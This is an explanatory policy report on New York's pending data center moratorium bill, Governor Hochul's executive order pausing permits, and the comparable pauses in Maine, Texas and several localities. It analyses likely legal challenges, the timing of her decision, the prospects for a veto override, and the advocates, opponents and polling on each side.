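The work may go faster this time because DEC has already studied one group of power-hungry computing facilities, DPS is leading the study under the governor's order, and data centers get far more political attention than bitcoin mines did. Still, even one precedent this bad is a good reason to doubt the governor's office's prediction that its study will be done within a year.

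If the study ran late, the bill's ban would still expire, as the cryptocurrency moratorium did, which would help developers. A late study would hurt them under the order. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) warned clients that DEC was holding their applications "for an indefinite period".

Kelles and Krueger both sponsored the cryptocurrency law. That may be why their original data center bill would have kept permits frozen until the agencies finished their work.

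### Why did Maine's moratorium fail?

In April 2026, Maine's Legislature approved what would have been the country's first statewide data center moratorium. The bill would have halted data centers of 20 MW or more, the same threshold as in New York's bill, for 18 months. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project already under way to build a data center at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Supporters lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override the veto.

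Mills's fairly narrow objection concerned one project in a town that had lost a major employer, and lawmakers could have met it by adding a sentence or two to their bill. Hochul could not make quite the same objection, because the New York bill already exempts data centers that have begun construction. But the exemption would not protect a developer who has land, a tenant and local approvals but has not started building.

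New Jersey enacted three laws in July 2026 on what data centers pay for electricity, but it did not pause construction. It had good reason to start with rates, because its utilities buy power in PJM, where data centers have driven up the cost of capacity. Its approach resembles the permanent provisions of the New York bill.

New York's and Maine's appear to be the only state legislatures that have passed a data center moratorium. Linklaters counted more than 300 data center bills in over 30 states in 2026, but Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, found only 14 legislatures with bills to restrict new construction.

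### Has any other state imposed a pause?

Texas has paused data center projects, although its pause is quite different from New York's. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott directed the state's utility regulator and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), they must finish the audit before any data center project moves forward. A project that does not meet their requirements will not be connected.

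Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) called Texas Governor Abbott's directive a moratorium, while DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* described it as a halt on permits. The directive is about connecting to the grid, so a data center that generated all its own power might avoid it. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large projects could face delays and that many others were not covered.

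The Texas audit should be much quicker than New York's studies because its scope is narrower. Texas has a serious problem with speculative requests, and officials want to know which projects are real. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and aimed to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). It is unclear whether ERCOT has finished.

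New York could apply this lesson by auditing NYISO's queue. Lawmakers could learn within months how much of the 14,000 MW developers intend to build, though an audit would not settle what data centers do to wetlands or farmland. Neither the bill nor the order delays permits only until that figure is known.

### How common are local moratoriums?

Cities and counties have moved faster than states. Linklaters counted more than 100 local moratoriums nationwide by the summer. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that in most states at least one city or county had moved to pause construction, but that governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York.

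One Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in July, according to an earlier story on the site that published Dalban's article. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data center applications, DCD reported. Loudoun has the largest concentration of data centers in the world and collects a lot of tax revenue from them, so its vote is less likely to reflect fear of an unfamiliar industry.

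These pauses complicate the argument that developers will leave New York. Thompson Hine wrote after Hochul's order that companies still had ample alternatives in the region, and compared New York with the much larger markets in Virginia and Texas. Texas and Loudoun County, Virginia, both announced pauses within about two months of the order. Developers can still go to places such as Pennsylvania, where lawmakers passed over several moratorium proposals, but a company choosing a site for the next ten years can no longer assume that other states will remain friendlier.

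A local moratorium is also easier to avoid than a state one. If a county stops accepting applications, the developer can apply in a neighboring county, which would share the same power grid and perhaps the same aquifer. That is a decent argument for statewide rules, even for people who dislike a statewide pause.

### Can a governor pause permits by order?

The governor can probably pause DEC permitting by executive order to some extent, but New York's courts have not decided a case quite like this one. The governor supervises DEC and can set its priorities, but cannot make new law by executive order, and the Legislature has already set deadlines for many of DEC's permit decisions.

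Two cases from New York's highest court give a rough idea of how far a governor can go by executive order. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), the court struck down an order that made state employees disclose their finances, because it went beyond anything the Legislature had authorized. In *Clark v. Cuomo* (1985), the court upheld an order that had state agencies help people register to vote, because it carried out a policy already in state law.

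The state would argue that Hochul's order is like the one in *Clark* because it has agencies carry out the kind of review that SEQRA already requires, but for a whole class of projects at once. A developer would answer that SEQRA does not let an agency stop processing applications while it writes a general study, and that the order conflicts with DEC's deadlines. The developer's argument seems somewhat stronger on the deadlines, since they are specific and the duty to study is general.

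A governor can suspend state laws during a declared disaster emergency, but Davis Polk's summary of the order mentions no such declaration.

The Legislature's passage of the bill could help either side. It shows most lawmakers want a pause, so Hochul is hardly defying them, but it also suggests they thought a pause required a new law.

### What claims could developers bring?

Thompson Hine expected legal challenges over the governor's authority, vested property rights, contracts, and applications that DEC was already reviewing. Some of these challenges look much stronger than others.

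**Pending applications.** New York courts generally apply the law in force when they decide a case, unless officials delayed the application in bad faith. A developer who has filed an application therefore usually has no right to a decision under the old rules. This would make the bill hard to challenge. It would help the state less in a case about the order, where the dispute is whether the governor changed the law at all.

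A developer might also try to use DEC's deadlines. For many state permits, if DEC misses its deadline to decide on a complete application, the applicant can send it a formal demand. If DEC does not answer within five working days, the law treats the permit as approved. This is risky because DEC can answer by denying the permit.

**Taking of property.** The US Constitution requires governments to pay for property they take, and a strict enough regulation can count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to construction around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts instead weigh the owner's losses, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the purpose of the rule.

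A claim against the bill would therefore be weak, because its ban lasts one year and the owner could still sell the land or build something else. But the justices suggested that courts should be more skeptical of moratoriums longer than a year, so a claim against the order would get stronger if the state's study ran late.

**Contracts.** If Stream bought its land in the town of Alabama and then could not build, it would lose money, but the state would not have changed the terms of the purchase contract. Owners of existing data centers might object that the bill's new electricity rates override deals they made with utilities, but courts have long allowed states to change utility rates despite such deals.

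**Wholesale power prices.** The bill's yearly price adjustment is more vulnerable in court. In *Hughes v. Talen* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a power plant a different price from the one set in PJM's federally regulated auction. New York's adjustment would change customers' rates, which states normally control, not the wholesale price. Opponents would still argue that the state was interfering with a federally regulated market.

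States can usually require American steel when they spend their own money. The bill would require it in private buildings, and a developer could argue that this unlawfully discriminates against foreign trade. This may be one of the stronger claims against the bill, but winning it would remove only the steel rule, not the moratorium.

### Has anyone sued?

Nobody appears to have sued over the executive order as of 5 December 2026. Thompson Hine knew of no lawsuits when it wrote about the order in the summer. The bill is not yet law, so nobody can challenge it in court. TeraWulf's case in Lansing concerns the town's records and meetings, and would not decide whether the state can pause permits.

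Developers have practical reasons to wait. The order might end before the last appeal does, and a company that sues DEC will still need its permits afterward. Davis Polk suggested a cheaper option, which is to consider redesigning a project to stay below 50 MW. (The bill would close off that route down to 20 MW.)

Greenidge's experience is not very encouraging either, even though the company won. It waited almost two and a half years for the ruling, much of that time on an appeal within DEC. The judge agreed that the department had the authority to deny the permit but found that it had done so in an "arbitrary and capricious" way. Greenidge could keep earning money from its plant during the dispute, whereas the developer of an unbuilt data center would be paying for land and lawyers with no income from the site.

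Some companies may already have missed the deadline to challenge the order. New York usually allows four months to challenge a state agency's decision, and four months from the order was 14 November. A later case is still possible, because a developer could argue that the four months start only when DEC refuses to process its application.

### Could the federal government override the pause?

Federal agencies have more power over how data centers connect to the grid than over where companies build them. In October 2025, the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads to transmission lines. FERC ordered major grid operators, including NYISO, to defend or change their rules, but has not yet ruled on their proposals. It is unclear whether FERC will also adopt a single national rule.

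Even a very favorable FERC rule would not let data centers avoid New York's pause. FERC could speed up a 300 MW data center's connection to the grid, but it cannot grant a state stormwater permit. FERC's decisions could affect the bill's permanent rules more, particularly if FERC divided the cost of new lines differently from the PSC.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws is also unlikely to affect the moratorium. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws the administration considers harmful, and directed White House advisers to propose a federal law that would override some of those laws. But the proposal is not supposed to override otherwise lawful state rules on data center infrastructure, except through general changes to permitting.

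The bill is also an odd target for an order about AI, because it classifies data centers by how much power they draw and treats one that trains AI models the same as one that stores bank records. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would need an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

Developers have a more specific argument under the Clean Air Act, which requires a decision within one year on a complete application for certain large new sources of pollution. DEC issues some air permits under that law, and a campus with its own gas-fired power plant might need one. The bill's one-year ban would leave DEC almost no time to approve an application that was complete when the ban began, although DEC could still meet the deadline by denying it. The governor's order avoids most of this conflict because it exempts applications that were complete by 14 July.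 A developer could still accuse DEC of refusing to call an application complete just to keep the one-year period from starting.

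## What can the governor do, by when, and who is pressing her?

Governor Hochul can sign the bill as written, sign it after lawmakers agree to change it, or veto it. Once the Legislature delivers the bill, she will have ten days to decide, not counting Sundays, so she will probably have to act by the end of December. She has not taken a public position. In the summer, both her staff and the bill's sponsor expected more negotiation, so a signature with changes looks somewhat more likely than a veto. But a veto would be easier for her now than in June, because her own pause would stay in force.

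### Why is a June bill still waiting in December?

New York's constitution limits how long the governor can take to act on a bill, but not how long the Legislature can take to deliver it to her. If lawmakers had delivered all of this year's roughly 750 bills when they left Albany, Hochul's lawyers would have had ten days to review hundreds of them. Instead, her office requests bills in batches, as Hughes explained. In early October, she still had not acted on more than half of the year's bills, which King (2026) described as not uncommon in *Hochul has yet to act on more than half the bills*.

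The system also lets a governor put off hard decisions. Hochul said of the process this summer, "We pressure test, we talk to people affected." Hughes noted that Hochul often leaves larger or more controversial bills until late in the year. In 2025, she did not decide on a bill allowing medical aid in dying until mid-December.

Legislative leaders can send the governor a bill before she asks for it. The Assembly holds the data center bill, so Speaker Heastie could have sent it to Hochul in September and forced her to decide before the election. Leaders rarely do this, partly because they need the governor's goodwill on hundreds of other bills.

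Hochul called up 61 bills in the second week of November. By 23 November she had signed 40 of them and vetoed the other 21 (Clark 2026, *Full list*). The data center bill was evidently not among them, since on 2 December Dalban described it as still on its way. By 5 December there was still no sign that it had been delivered.

### When does she have to decide?

Hochul has until the end of the year to act on the bill, according to *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026). The exact deadline depends on when the legislature delivers the bill to her.

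| If the Legislature delivers the bill on | Her ten days end on |
|---|---|
| Monday 7 December | Friday 18 December |
| Monday 14 December | Friday 25 December |
| Friday 18 December | Wednesday 30 December |

If she neither signed nor vetoed the bill in that time, it would become law unless the Legislature had adjourned for good. Its leaders usually recess in June but keep the session technically open for the rest of the year, so this rule would probably apply.

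After a final adjournment, the governor has 30 days to sign the bill. If she does nothing, it dies, which is called a pocket veto. If the Legislature sends her the bill very late in the year, her decision could come in January. For example, the Legislature passed the Grieving Families Act, which would have let families claim more in wrongful death lawsuits, in June 2022, and Hochul vetoed it on 30 January 2023.

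### What would each choice change?

| Hochul's choice | Data centers of 20 to 50 MW | Data centers of 50 MW or more | Permanent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign as written | No new DEC permits for a year, unless exempt | Most wait until both pauses end | Take effect on the bill's schedule |
| Sign with a chapter amendment | Depends on the agreement | At least the order's pause | Become law as written, then change in 2027 |
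| Veto | Can still get permits | Most wait until DPS finishes its study | None from this bill |

**Signing the bill as written** would start the moratorium that day, because the New York State Senate's text takes effect immediately. Its drafting problems would also become law, including the hearing rule that could delay permit renewals for existing data centers.

Signing the bill would also partly address a complaint about the executive order. In *Gov. Hochul*, a call to a rally, Climate Families NY accused the governor of hurrying through a "shoddy environmental review that would end the moratorium". The bill would limit the effect of finishing that review early, though it would not improve the review itself. If DPS finished in July 2027, the order would release the larger projects, but a bill signed this December would hold most of them for another five months.

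**Signing it with a chapter amendment** is the usual way to fix a New York bill that has already passed. The governor's lawyers and the sponsors agree on the changes, she signs the original bill, and the Legislature passes the changes in a second bill early the next year. The original becomes law as soon as she signs it, and the promise to amend it is political, not legally binding, although Greenberg Traurig described the signing as "contingent on" the Legislature's agreement. In this case a new Legislature would have to keep the promise, since newly elected members take their seats in January. Lawmakers usually keep these promises, because a governor they had misled could veto their later bills.

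For a few months, DEC would have to follow the original text while knowing that parts of it were about to change. A developer denied a permit in February might qualify for one in April.

Hochul used this method in December 2025 on the RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. She signed the bill after lawmakers agreed to rewrite much of it.

**A veto** would not affect projects the order already covers. DEC could keep issuing permits to smaller projects, and the bill's rules on rates, renewable power, wages and host communities would not take effect unless regulators or a later Legislature adopted similar ones. Hochul could still extend her pause to smaller data centers by lowering the order's threshold to 20 MW herself.

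She could also put her own version of the permanent rules in next year's budget, which she must propose by 1 February. New York's constitution gives the governor unusual control over the budget's wording, because lawmakers can cut her spending items but have little power to rewrite her bills. That gives her a reason to prefer a veto to a compromise, and environmental groups a reason to want her signature now. In its letter-writing campaign *Gov Hochul*, NY Renews accused her of weakening environmental protections "behind closed doors" in an earlier budget.

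### Which parts are under negotiation?

The hearing rule is the only part of the bill that Gonzalez, its sponsor, has publicly said is likely to be negotiated. She told Axios in July that the talks would probably include clearer guidelines for public hearings. Hochul's staff said more generally that the bill raised complicated policy questions. The talks began before the bill passed. Heastie said on 2 June that lawmakers had already discussed the proposal with the governor's office, Bloomberg Government reported.

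Another obvious change would be to raise the size threshold to 50 MW. That would match the order but remove most of what the bill's moratorium adds, so the sponsors would be giving up a pause to save the permanent rules.

Some opponents might accept such a trade. Ed Nadeau, the head of the state's pipe trades union, objected only to the freeze, which he feared would cost his members a year of construction work, according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. "We want these jobs," he said. An amendment that dropped the freeze and kept the wage rules would meet his objection, and the largest projects would still have to wait under the order. The amendment would not satisfy the Business Council, which objects to the permanent rules too.

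Hochul can't make these changes alone, because a New York governor can strike individual items only from spending bills.

### Could the Legislature override a veto?

The bill had enough votes in June to override a veto, but an override is very unlikely. It would take two-thirds of all members elected to each house, so absences do not lower the number of votes needed.

| | Votes needed | Votes in June | Yes votes it could lose |
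|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 42 of 63 | 43 or 44 | 1 or 2 |
| Assembly | 100 of 150 | 102 | 2 |

Three senators and nine Assembly seats were missing from the June votes, so supporters might gain a few votes. They might also lose some, because a Democrat who voted for the bill when Hochul had not objected to it might not vote to overrule a governor of the same party who had just won reelection.

Timing is a bigger obstacle to an override. Hochul would return a vetoed bill to the Assembly, where it started, and both houses would have to vote again before the legislative term ends on 31 December. If she vetoed the bill on 18 December, legislative leaders would have less than two weeks, including Christmas, to call members back to Albany. If she vetoed it on 30 December, they would have one day. The new Legislature, which meets on 6 January, could not override the veto and would have to pass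 a new bill.

Overrides are rare in New York even when there is more time. Lawmakers overrode more than 100 of Governor George Pataki's budget vetoes in 2003, but they do not appear to have overridden any of Hochul's since she took office in 2021. Most vetoes come after the legislature has finished its session for the year, and its leaders can usually get more by negotiating a new bill with the governor than by overriding her veto.

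A large majority in the legislature does not guarantee Hochul's signature. Last month, on 20 November, she vetoed a bill that had passed almost unanimously. The bill, by Gonzalez and Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, would have made generative AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reported that trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it.

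That veto is only weak evidence of how Hochul will act on the data center bill. Her main concern was free speech, which has little to do with permits or electricity rates. But she also criticized the vetoed bill's "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", and she could say the same about a renewable power rule that treats every site alike. A few weeks earlier, she had signed another of Gonzalez's AI bills, which limits the chatbot features that companies can offer to children.

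### How has Hochul's position changed?

Hochul opposed a statewide pause in the spring, ordered one in the summer and campaigned on it in the fall. In May she told reporters, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium," and said she did not want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. Shortly before the June vote, the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban* reported that she had suggested letting local governments decide about data centers.

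When Hochul issued her order in July, she said that 30 pending applications had helped convince her to "step back and let the state take control". That number is close to Gonzalez's count of the data centers in NYISO's queue, so she was probably referring to requests to connect to the grid, not applications for DEC permits.

Hochul then tried to present the pause as friendly to business, which Curi (2026), in *Kathy Hochul's business-friendly data center plan*, described as an attempt to find a position for Democrats that was not explicitly anti-business. By late September, Hochul was running a campaign ad about the moratorium (Krichevsky, 2026, *Hochul runs on halting data centers in new ad*). Her Republican opponent, Nassau County Executive Bruce Blakeman, opposed the pause and accused her of "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world". Hochul replied in their debate that she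 was "pro-technology, pro-innovation".

She still had no position on the bill in late October, but she told Campbell that whatever she decided, data centers would have to "bring their own power" or pay more for electricity, and that host communities should receive millions of dollars in benefits. The bill covers both subjects, but it charges data centers for the costs they cause instead of letting them choose between supplying power and paying more. She may therefore disagree with the sponsors more about the details of permanent rules, and who writes them, than about whether the state needs them.

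Hochul won another four-year term on 3 November. In *Data centers became decisive issue for NYS voters*, Viera (2026) called her victory convincing and reported that people expect her to introduce stronger data center policy in 2027. She could do that by vetoing the bill and proposing her own, or by signing it and seeking amendments. She does not appear to have said since the election which she prefers.

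### Who is urging her to sign?

Environmental groups and the bill's sponsors have led the campaign, which began before Hochul issued her order and has continued since.

- **13 July:** Food & Water Watch's *100+ Groups to Gov. Hochul* (2026) announced the joint letter asking her to sign immediately. The signers included faith and consumer groups and the NAACP's New York State Conference. She announced her own pause the next day.
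- **14 July:** Earthjustice welcomed the order but said it would keep pressing her to sign the bill.
- **6 August:** Rockland County, state lawmakers and local activists called for her signature, according to News 12's *Calls grow in Rockland for Gov. Hochul to sign Responsible Data Center* (2026).
- **22 to 30 August:** Gonzalez and Food & Water Watch planned visits to more than a dozen existing or proposed sites, in a tour that the Office of Senator Kristen Gonzalez's *The NY Fights AI Data Centers Tour* advertised. About 200 people gathered in Lansing around this time to support the bill, as *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* reported.
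- **November:** NY Renews asked supporters to congratulate Hochul on her reelection and urge her to sign this bill and two others by the end of the year.
- **2 December:** More than 100 people rallied with Gonzalez, by Food & Water Watch's count in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The organizers had chosen the street outside Hochul's Manhattan office.

These crowds are small for a state of almost 20 million people. The turnout of 200 in Lansing is more impressive because the town has only about 11,000 people. If everyone in the crowd lived there, they would be nearly 2% of the population.

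The order somewhat weakened the campaign. Gonzalez herself told Axios in July that she was "really supportive" of the governor's approach. She has also tried to influence the order's study, and submitted comments on its draft scope on 6 November, according to the New York State Senate's list of her press releases. This is sensible preparation for a veto, because the study would then be the main way to get stronger rules before lawmakers could pass another bill.

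French (2026), in *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*, reported in late July that lawmakers still wanted a role of their own. The election has weakened one source of pressure, since Hochul no longer needs to worry about angering the bill's supporters just before an election. But Gonzalez said in an interview that the results had strengthened the case for more safeguards (*Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer*).

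### Who opposes the bill?

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the executive order. Its president, Julie Samuels, told Campbell in October that Hochul had taken "a pretty moderate position". In June, Samuels had urged Hochul to veto the bill, according to a news story reposted in Awesome Capital's *NY set to pass one year pause on data* (2026). The same story quoted a business representative who planned to seek a veto or "reasonable changes through chapter amendments".

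Hochul's order gave the industry something to support instead of the bill. It stops the largest projects for now but leaves open the cost of power and the size of community payments, which companies can try to influence. Business groups would probably accept amendments that softened the renewable power and steel rules.

### What do voters want?

New Yorkers support a pause, but few choose a governor because of it. A Siena University poll in August found that voters backed Hochul's moratorium two to one. In September, 63% told Siena they would not want a data center near their part of the state after the moratorium ended.

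When Quinnipiac University asked likely voters in October what mattered most in choosing between Hochul and Blakeman, only 2% said AI data centers, compared with 22% for the economy and 19% for the cost of living. These results are hard to reconcile with the headline on Viera's article, which called data centers a "decisive issue". Some voters who chose the cost of living may have been thinking of their electric bills, but the poll does not show how many.

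The polls are also a poor guide to support for the bill. Siena asked in August about the governor's moratorium, not the bill. A voter who supported the moratorium might want the stricter bill too, or might think Hochul had already dealt with the problem.
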